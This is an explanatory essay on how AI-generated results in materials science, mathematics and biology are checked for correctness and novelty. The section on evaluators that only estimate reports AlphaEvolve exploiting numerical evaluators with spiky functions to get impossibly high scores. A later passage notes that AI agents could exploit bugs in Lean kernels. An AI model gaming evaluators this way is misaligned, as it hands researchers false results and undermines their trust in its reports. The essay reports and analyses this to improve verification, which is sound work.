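In *Navigating Order-(Dis)order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026) use symmetry to look for artificial orderings. Because ordering lowers a crystal's symmetry, the ordered crystal's symmetries are a subset of those of its disordered "parent".

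The program reverses this process. It starts with an ordered crystal, works out which more symmetrical structures could have produced it, and searches the ICSD for a disordered compound that matches one of them. For example, it traces one ordered form of Cu₂GeS₃, in which copper and germanium occupy separate sites, to a recorded parent in which the two metals share a site. Related crystals can contain the elements in different proportions, so the program doesn't use the strict formula rule that probably let TaCr₂O₆ pass as new.

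Yamazaki's team tested the method on 35 compounds that the A-Lab had reported making. It found disordered parents for 21 of them (60%), including three for which Leeman and colleagues had suspected a parent but had not identified one. The team then applied it to larger collections:

| Ordered crystals | Share with a known disordered parent |
|---|---|
| MP-20, a subset of the Materials Project | 23.3% |
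| MatterGen, trained on MP-20 | 6.9% |
| Ordered crystals in the ICSD | 6.1% |
| MatterGen, trained on its full dataset | 3.7% |
| WyFormer, trained on MP-20 | 3.4% |
| WyFormer, trained on MatterGen's full dataset | 1.0% |
| Sample of 50,000 stable GNoME crystals | 0.7% |

The direct effect on MatterGen's novelty rate is therefore small. Even if its usual check had counted every traced crystal as new, removing them would lower the rate by 3.7 percentage points, from 61% to about 57%.

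These shares are minimums, because the program can recognise a parent only if someone has made and recorded it. GNoME's share is 0.7%, whereas Jakob and colleagues estimate that over 80% of its crystals are probably disordered. Both figures can be right, because many GNoME crystals combine elements that nobody has tried together, so the disordered compound may be likely to form but missing from the database.

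An ordered crystal can exist even if its disordered parent is already known. Chemists have reported a disordered relative for about 6% of the ordered crystals in the ICSD, and some compounds change from one form to the other with temperature. Peng and Zhong (2026), in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, describe order as a matter of degree, with many materials between fully ordered and fully disordered. Any program that classifies two crystals as "same" or "different" therefore needs a cutoff somewhere in that range.

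Yamazaki and colleagues argue that generators with built-in symmetry rules, such as WyFormer, are two to four times less likely to produce disguised versions of known compounds. WyFormer has the lowest share of these in both comparisons, but DiffCSP++, which also uses symmetry rules, has a share of 4.5%, slightly more than the 4.2% for FlowMM, which doesn't use them.

Many of the traced crystals from generators without such rules have no symmetry beyond the repetition of the cell. Fewer than 1% of the crystals in the ICSD lack such symmetry, compared with almost half of some generators' output. The usual stability test rarely removes them. Yamazaki's team calculated energies for such crystals from MatterGen and another generator, MiAD, and found that roughly 80% to 90% were within 100 meV of the hull.

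It is unclear whether this method would have caught TaCr₂O₆, because it mainly covers orderings that fit inside the parent's smallest cell, and MatterGen's predicted crystal needs three stacked rutile cells.

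## Known results presented as new in mathematics and biology

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive credited GPT-5 with ten mathematical solutions. They were correct, but mathematicians had already published them, so they were not new, whereas there was at least some room to argue that MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆ was.

### The GPT-5 announcement

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the problems marked open into ChatGPT and received a reference to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another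 11.

Sellke correctly wrote that the ten Erdős problems were "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". "Found solutions" could mean either working them out or looking them up, but "previously unsolved" was wrong because the problems had already been solved.

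Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025)). GPT-5 had found papers that he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI researchers acknowledged that the model had located existing papers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

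The model's work was more useful than Olson (2025) suggested in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* by writing that it had simply scraped answers off the internet. A paper can settle one of Erdős's problems without mentioning Erdős, and Bloom had missed the solutions to these ten despite curating the list. Finding them saves other people from working on solved problems. It also serves one of Bloom's original aims, to clear away the obscure problems and leave a core that shows where mathematics is stuck. But nobody learned a new theorem; at most, people learned that existing theorems answered Erdős's questions.

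### Sorting old solutions from new ones

Two months later, a team led by Google DeepMind ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave a research agent called Aletheia all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these and judged 63 technically correct, but 50 of the 63 answered a misread or misstated version of the problem. The remaining 13 fell into four categories:

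| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Gave the first known solution | 2 |
| Partial AI solution | Gave the first known solution to one part | 3 |
| Independent rediscovery | Worked out a solution that people later found in the literature | 3 |
| Literature identification | Found a published solution | 5 |

Only the first two categories count as new, so eight of the 13 answers were already known. The longest and hardest part of the project was finding out whether someone had already published the proofs and whether they addressed the intended problem, rather than checking that they were correct. The number of new results fell from nine to five as the team searched further and consulted outside experts. None of the four removed results had a mathematical error.

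The third category is the least secure. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's logs to check that it had not copied the published solutions, but the logs can't rule out what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model may have absorbed a proof during training and reproduced it without citing it.

They also say that none of the five new results would make a research paper by itself, and that one follows immediately from published theorems. They think it quite likely that people had already worked out some of the answers and never bothered to publish them.

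Amateurs have also presented known results as new. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and Liam Price had used a language model to solve Erdős problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. Barreto, who later became one of Feng's co-authors, admitted the mistake, said it was his second of the kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

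### Genuine solutions

By 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had given Barreto and Price a solution to problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. This one held up, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously and that no earlier solution was known in the literature. He added that people had already found similar results with similar proofs. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier work, apparently by the mathematician Carl Pomerance.

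For the first few months, most of the progress still came from literature search. Tao started a public page to track AI contributions, and Scientific American reported in February 2026 that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October, mostly by finding old papers.

In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reported that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives a stricter count. The nine are formal statements that cover only seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants. By that count, the agent unambiguously resolved four of the seven, whether it resolved a fifth depends on what "density" means, and the other two remain open.

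The unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, leaves much less doubt. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős had conjectured in 1946. Bloom, who had criticised the use of his site as a benchmark because so many of its problems were obscure, calls the AI solutions to this problem and two others (146 and 183) a watershed. All three were famous, and many researchers had published partial results on them, so a forgotten solution was unlikely. Since then AI has gone well beyond Erdős's list. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that dozens of open problems were solved within a few months by AI or with heavy AI help, including the Riemann hypothesis in November.

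According to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Bloom's database went from 352 solved and 640 unsolved problems in September 2025 to 576 solved and 645 unsolved on 17 October 2026. The unsolved total hardly changed because Bloom kept adding problems. Over those 13 months, 177 entries changed from unsolved to solved, but this includes solutions by people and solutions rediscovered in existing papers, so it is not a count of AI discoveries.

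### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

In biology, a correct hypothesis can be partly contained in what its author has already read. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents built on the Gemini language model, proposes, criticises and ranks hypotheses. Google tested it on a question about bacteria that a team at Imperial College London had already answered in work not yet published.

The Imperial team wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had reached so many different species of bacteria. Cf-PICIs are mobile pieces of DNA that carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance between bacteria. They travel like phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a protein shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and the tail largely determines which species the phage can enter. A cf-PICI makes its own shell but no tail. The team concluded that cf-PICIs use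 tails from a variety of phages.

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that the system ranked this explanation first after two days, "with only minimal background information". Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) specifies that the system received the team's research question, introduction and list of references. A feature in Nature explains that the system could also search the internet.

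The papers given to Co-Scientist included the team's own from 2023, whose title said that these elements steal phage tails to spread in nature. The team then thought that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside cells. The New Scientist article *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* suggests that Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer because it missed the limitation that had held the researchers back. José Penadés, who led the Imperial research, agreed that the ingredients were available: "Everything was already published, but in different bits."

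So the hypothesis was a short step from the inputs, although the experts had been slow to take it. Penadés defends the result on that ground, saying that the system put the pieces together, that other AI systems his team tried did not, and that some failed even when given the paper with the answer. The comparison is useful but would be more convincing with the prompts and the number of attempts. Penadés had received no funding from Google, though he co-authored the Co-Scientist paper. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, and called the study "more of a showcase paper".

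A better test would withhold the 2023 paper, or give the same material to microbiologists who had not heard the answer and count how many guessed it. Without such a test, it is hard to tell how much of the answer came from the system and how much from the introduction that framed the question.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* compares Co-Scientist's two days with the "most of a decade" that the Imperial team needed. The comparison is unfair to the team because its 2023 paper was among the system's inputs, and because the team also had to show by experiment that the hypothesis was true, which Co-Scientist did not do. The Co-Scientist paper does describe the result as recapitulating the team's discovery, and the answer itself was unpublished, so the system can't have copied it from a paper.

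The paper also reports that Co-Scientist suggested KIRA6 as a treatment for acute myeloid leukaemia, and the candidate is described as "completely novel" in one figure caption. The system's own review, however, rated the idea as moderately novel, because researchers had already explored the protein that KIRA6 blocks as a target in this cancer, but not with this drug.

### Robin and ripasudil

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, made a similar claim that an AI system had identified a new treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The drug was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The abstract states that nobody had proposed it before for the dry form of the disease.

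Given only the disease's name, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms to study. Its top-ranked mechanism was helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 drugs. The researchers tested five, including Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. After that drug did well, Robin suggested more candidates. Of the ten the researchers tested, ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, had the largest effect.

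Much of the reasoning was already in print, as Ghareeb and colleagues say in their discussion:

- Researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow, and for related retinal diseases.
- Others had shown that the retinal cells of patients with macular degeneration are poor at phagocytosis.
- One paper in Robin's own search had reported that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in such cells from human donors.

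The part that may still be new is the proposal to use these drugs for dry macular degeneration because of their effect on phagocytosis. Ghareeb and colleagues claim to be the first to propose this, a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. Someone who had read the three findings together might well have thought of it. They respond that drug repurposing often works this way. They cite dabrafenib, a cancer drug that was found to protect hearing about ten years after its molecular action was well understood, and argue that a system that connects such facts sooner would be valuable. That is a good argument for building Robin, but it implies that the novelty is in the connection rather than the biology.

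The size of the effect is uncertain too. Robin's data-analysis agent found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, but a human analysis of the same experiment, in the supplement, found a 1.75-fold increase. The experiment also used cells in a dish, with fluorescent beads in place of real debris, so it was premature to call ripasudil a "treatment" rather than a "candidate".

*Nature* published both systems on 19 May 2026. Nature Asia (2026) reports that both teams present their systems as collaborators for scientists and that the proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

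### Uncredited sources in research proposals

Co-Scientist and Robin are single cases that their developers chose to publish. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tried to measure how often AI-written research ideas repeat earlier work. They were responding to a larger study in which experts with no reason to suspect copying had rated a language model's proposals as more novel than people's. Gupta and Pruthi told their own experts to assume that each document was plagiarised and to look for the source.

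Thirteen language technology researchers examined 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them as new proposals on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were showcase examples, four from the earlier study and ten from The AI Scientist, a system whose creators include Robert Lange and David Ha of the kernel project at Sakana. The experts scored each document from 1 to 5, where 1 meant it was original, 4 meant a large part came from two or three papers without credit, and 5 meant its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors to ask whether they agreed.

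Authors who could be reached confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The share was 36% when cases with unreachable authors were included. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were examples that developers had showcased. The confirmed rate was 36% among all showcased examples and 19% among the new proposals, but with so few documents the difference could be chance.

One showcase proposal measured a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had described the same method under the name "weighted adjacency matrix", and its authors confirmed the match. None of the experts in the original study had noticed the overlap.

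The instruction to assume plagiarism probably pushed the scores up. In four cases the source authors lowered them by two points or more, and the 24% figure reflects the lower scores. A more serious gap is that the experts did not search human-written proposals in the same way, so the share of those that would get a 4 or 5 is unknown. The study shows that the problem is common in AI-written proposals, but not that it is more common than in human-written ones.

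To test automatic detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They then measured how often two language models recognised the copying:

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

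Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 proposals they were tested on. The models were thus fairly good at comparing two texts but much worse at finding the right text to compare. These are 2024 models, and later ones search better. For example, GPT-5 found papers on the Erdős problems that a specialist had missed, and a novelty check requires that kind of search.

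### Why a failed search proves little

Calling a result new, unlike calling it correct, is a claim about everything ever published. A single earlier paper can refute the claim, and a search that finds none cannot fully confirm it because it may have missed one.

The Erdős problems show that old results can be overlooked in many kinds of sources. A 1981 paper answered problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors seem not to have known they had solved a problem. Problem 397 was nearly the same as a question on a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a search of research journals would not cover. A 1947 paper by Marshall Hall contained a counterexample that settled problem 707 decades before Erdős posed it. Gaps in databases also let MatterGen's Cr₂MoO₆ pass as new.

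A literature search that finds most known results can still leave many false claims of novelty. Suppose that 60 of 100 correct solutions are already in the literature, close to the share in Feng's study, and that a search finds 48 of those 60 (80%). The remaining 52 solutions look new, but 12 of them (23%) are already known.

A solution with no precedent may still contain little that is new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a famous problem can be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Feng and colleagues therefore describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty, meaning that later searches can lower their count of five new results but not raise it.

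## What exact verifiers establish and what they leave open

A computer can sometimes determine conclusively whether a result is correct, even if the system that produced it is unreliable, because only the check has to be trusted. However, no literature search can fully confirm that a result is new.

### Strassen's seven multiplications

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Let the first matrix have rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second (e, f) and (g, h). The top-left entry of the product should be ae + bg. Strassen's method first computes seven products:

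- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
- m₄ = d(g − e)
- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top-left entry is then m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇. It is hard to see why this should work, but checking it takes only school algebra:

- m₁ = ae + ah + de + dh
- m₄ = dg − de
- −m₅ = −ah − bh
- m₇ = bg + bh − dg − dh

In the sum of the four lines, the terms ah, de, dh, dg and bh cancel, leaving ae + bg. The same method confirms the other entries, m₃ + m₅, m₂ + m₄ and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆.

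The check on a seven-product formula for multiplying 2×2 matrices is the same whether Strassen, a student or a language model found it. There are 16 ways to pair an entry of the first matrix with an entry of the second, and each of the four outputs needs the right coefficient for each pair. Of these 64 coefficients, eight must be 1 and the rest 0. A single wrong sign in the seven products would change at least one coefficient.

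The expansion never swaps the order of two factors, so the letters can also stand for matrices, for which xy and yx usually differ. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Repeating this for larger n × n matrices makes the number of multiplications grow like n^2.807 instead of n³.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

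FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from December 2023, produced one of the first language-model results on an open mathematical problem, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). The problem was about cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, in a grid with three positions along each axis, in which no three points form a line. Three points form a line if their positions along every axis are either all the same or all different. Players of the card game Set look for such lines in four dimensions.

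The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set in it had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can check all 130,816 pairs in the new set and confirm that the third point is never in the set.

The language model produced the 512 points indirectly, by writing short Python functions that ranked the points of the grid. A fixed program then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, works on whole files of code. According to a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce, FunSearch worked on 10 to 20 lines of code and used millions of model samples, while AlphaEvolve works on hundreds of lines and uses thousands of samples. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode, each new program also tries to improve the best construction so far. Programs that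 search broadly tend to do well early, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to do better later.

The verifier examines only the object these programs produce. One of the simplest examples is a difference base, a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference base for n = 6, since 1 − 0 = 1, 6 − 4 = 2, 4 − 1 = 3, and so on. Mathematicians want the square of the set's size, divided by n, to be as small as possible. For this set, the ratio is 16/6, or about 2.67. The previous best known set had 128 numbers and reached n = 6,166, for a ratio of 2.6571. AlphaEvolve lowered this to 2.6390, and anyone can confirm the result by subtracting whole numbers. But the check does not show how the set was found, and AlphaEvolve beat the old record only after the researchers gave it code for a known construction.

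Other objects need more careful checking because computers round most numbers. The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central one without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, since six coins fit around a seventh on a table. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. During the search, the evaluator added up the overlaps between all pairs of balls. Because of rounding, this total rarely reaches exactly zero, but a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough to prove that a valid arrangement exists.

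One way to finish such a proof is to scale up the centres and round their coordinates to whole numbers. If the smallest distance between any two of the resulting points is at least the largest distance from the origin to any point, then their directions are all at least 60° apart, so the balls don't overlap. The squared distances are whole numbers, so the comparison is exact.

An arrangement of 593 balls proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593. The best known upper bound is 868, and no search for arrangements can lower it. Such records can also be beaten quickly. On one problem about step functions, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 by a different method, and a longer AlphaEvolve run reached 0.961. All these bounds were correct, but none of the checks could show how much further they could be improved.

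### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result improves on the 49 multiplications that Strassen's method needs for 4 × 4 matrices. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as the first method that multiplies 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications and also works on blocks. The check is the same as in the 2 × 2 case but covers 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, of which 64 must be 1 and the rest 0.

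After the announcement, commenters pointed to older methods that seemed to do as well or better. Shmuel Winograd had published one in 1968 that also needs 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, and Abraham Waksman got this down to 46 in 1970. Winograd's method uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

Each entry of a 4 × 4 product is a sum of four terms, so it takes two multiplications of the first kind, or 32 for all 16 entries. The products x₁x₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix and the products y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so the program can compute each once and reuse it. This adds 8 multiplications for the rows and 8 for the columns, for a total of 48.

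Expanding the right-hand side of Winograd's identity gives y₂x₂ where the left-hand side has x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so Winograd's method fails on blocks and can't be repeated on larger and larger matrices, while AlphaEvolve's can. Both methods pass an exact check against their own specifications, and "48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices" describes both. Whether AlphaEvolve's result was new depends on whether the method has to work on blocks, a condition that a headline is likely to leave out.

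*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) soon removed the need for complex numbers. It also converted another AlphaEvolve method, which multiplies a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix with 63 multiplications, into a form that uses only fractions.

AlphaEvolve's record is for 4 × 4 matrices, and the practical gain is small. Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves 2% at each level of recursion, or about 19% after ten levels, when the matrices have about a million rows. Strassen's method is also a weak baseline for very large matrices. Theorists already had methods whose number of operations grows like n^2.373, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released one in October 2026 that grows like n^2.25.

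### Evaluators that only estimate

Some of AlphaEvolve's evaluators were not exact, and the search exploited their errors. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". It appeared in the first problem they tried, where the goal was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score involved integrals, or areas under curves, which the evaluator estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score.

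Suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at 100 evenly spaced points. A function that equals 1 within 0.0001 of each point and 0 everywhere else gets an estimated area of 1. Its true area is 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 times too high. Using 1,000 points would expose this function, but the search could then find another with spikes at the new points.

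As a remedy, Georgiev and colleagues recommend restricting the candidates to step functions of limited height, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. That setup improved the previous bounds on several related problems. With one sample per step, the average in the example above equals the exact area. The overlap between a step function and its shifted copy also changes linearly between consecutive whole-step shifts. The smallest overlap must therefore occur at a whole-step shift or at the end of the range, so only a short list of shifts needs checking instead of infinitely many.

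Another loophole came from evaluators testing a condition only at certain points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, x² − 1.1x + 0.3015 is positive at every multiple of 0.1, so it would pass a test at those points, but at 0.55 it is −0.001. An exact test computes the discriminant, 1.1² − 4 × 0.3015 = 0.004, which is positive, so the curve must cross zero.

For a problem with longer polynomials, the researchers wrote a fast verifier that used ordinary rounded arithmetic, which left gaps, and a slower but more reliable one that used exact fractions. It would be sensible to search with the fast verifier and announce only results that pass the slow one, although the search can then waste much of its time on candidates that the slow one rejects.

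A few of the evaluators had no exact version. In one problem, the goal was to arrange thin slanted boxes so that they overlap heavily and together fill little space, and the evaluator estimated that volume from random points. The reported improvements are probably real, since they appear for many different numbers of boxes, but they are estimates rather than proofs.

### What Lean checks

Lean checks a proof down to the basic rules of logic. Until recently, writing a proof in such detail took enormous effort. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 work-years to formalise, according to his *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

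Nobody has to read those lines, because a small program called the kernel checks every proof. Suppose a proof applies the theorem "every prime greater than 2 is odd" to the number 7. The kernel requires a proof that 7 is prime and another that 7 is greater than 2, and rejects the step if either is missing. Mistakes by the language model or other software that helped write the proof therefore do no harm.

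The kernel itself can have bugs, and in 2026 AI tools became good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, describes a short spike of bugs that year in the kernel and in other programs that check Lean proofs. He says he has yet to see an AI agent exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers by different authors, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

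The most thorough check so far was of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
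2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib, and two programs compared it with the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. The proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the details of many of these tests. One checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland also lists the proof's axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. The list matters because anyone can declare a new axiom, including the theorem they want to prove, and the kernel will then accept a one-line proof. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

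Even after a verifier accepts a proof, people still have to read the formal statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, this is two lines of code, which state that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Readers also have to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which many people have used and examined.

Other statements are much longer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog for mathematicians, cites the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof, but about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and as of November nobody was known to have checked them all. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, without any proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond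 Mathlib.

### The proofs of October and November 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean version. Subhash Khot posed the conjecture in 2002. It is about puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns and the value of one fixes the other, such as x − y = 3 on a clock with k hours. The conjecture is roughly that, for a large enough k, finding a solution that satisfies just 1% of the rules is NP-hard, even when some solution satisfies 99% of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The conjecture implies that the standard approximation methods for many optimisation problems are the best possible, unless every problem in that family has a fast solution.

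Only some of the manuscripts had Lean versions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers and patched 14 because of a sign error, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). None of the three had a version in Lean, whose kernel catches sign errors that a tired reader can miss.

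A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't cover its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but someone who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

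In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, too, the two differ only in the signs of their terms. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works out both for the 3 × 3 matrix of the numbers 1 to 9 and gets 0 for the determinant and 450 for the permanent. Written out in full, both have n! terms for an n × n matrix, which is more than two quintillion when n = 20. Shortcuts can compute the determinant quickly, but the new proofs show that no sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent quickly, at least for ordinary numbers.

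In some number systems, 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are then the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A theorem that the permanent is hard in every number system would therefore be false. As 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) explains, a proof for these systems has to use another formula. Anthropic's paper covers every field (a number system with the usual four operations), so its readers have to check which formulas the Lean theorem is about.

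Anthropic's Lean proof has about 73,000 lines in 324 files (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). OpenAI's, released less than four hours later, has about 440,000 lines. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). Having both also helps check the definitions, because a mistake in one company's definitions would probably not appear in the other's.

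### When the statement is easier than the problem

Some misstatements can be detected because they make the theorem false, and so unprovable. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but its kernel will not accept any proof of it. For the same reason, the proof by Axiom's system of its version of the classification of simple groups is good evidence that the definitions are right, since an error in one of them would probably have made the theorem false.

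A misstatement that makes the problem easier is more dangerous, because the verifier can then accept a proof of the wrong problem. This happened with Erdős problem 124. The problem starts with whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of the chosen numbers.

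At the end of November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved in Lean that the answer is yes. Nguyễn (2025) started a discussion of the result among Lean users, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Within the hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that the first step was for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who had run the system, believed the statement was faithful to the wording on Bloom's website.

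Harmonic's AI Aristotle proved the Erdős problem as worded, but the wording made it too easy. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result, Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof.

Brown's criterion applies to a list of whole numbers in increasing order that starts with 1. If each number is at most 1 more than the sum of all the earlier ones, then every positive whole number is a sum of different entries in the list. The powers of 3, 4 and 7, including 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰, give the list 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. The entries before 27 add up to 42, so 27 is well below the limit of 43.

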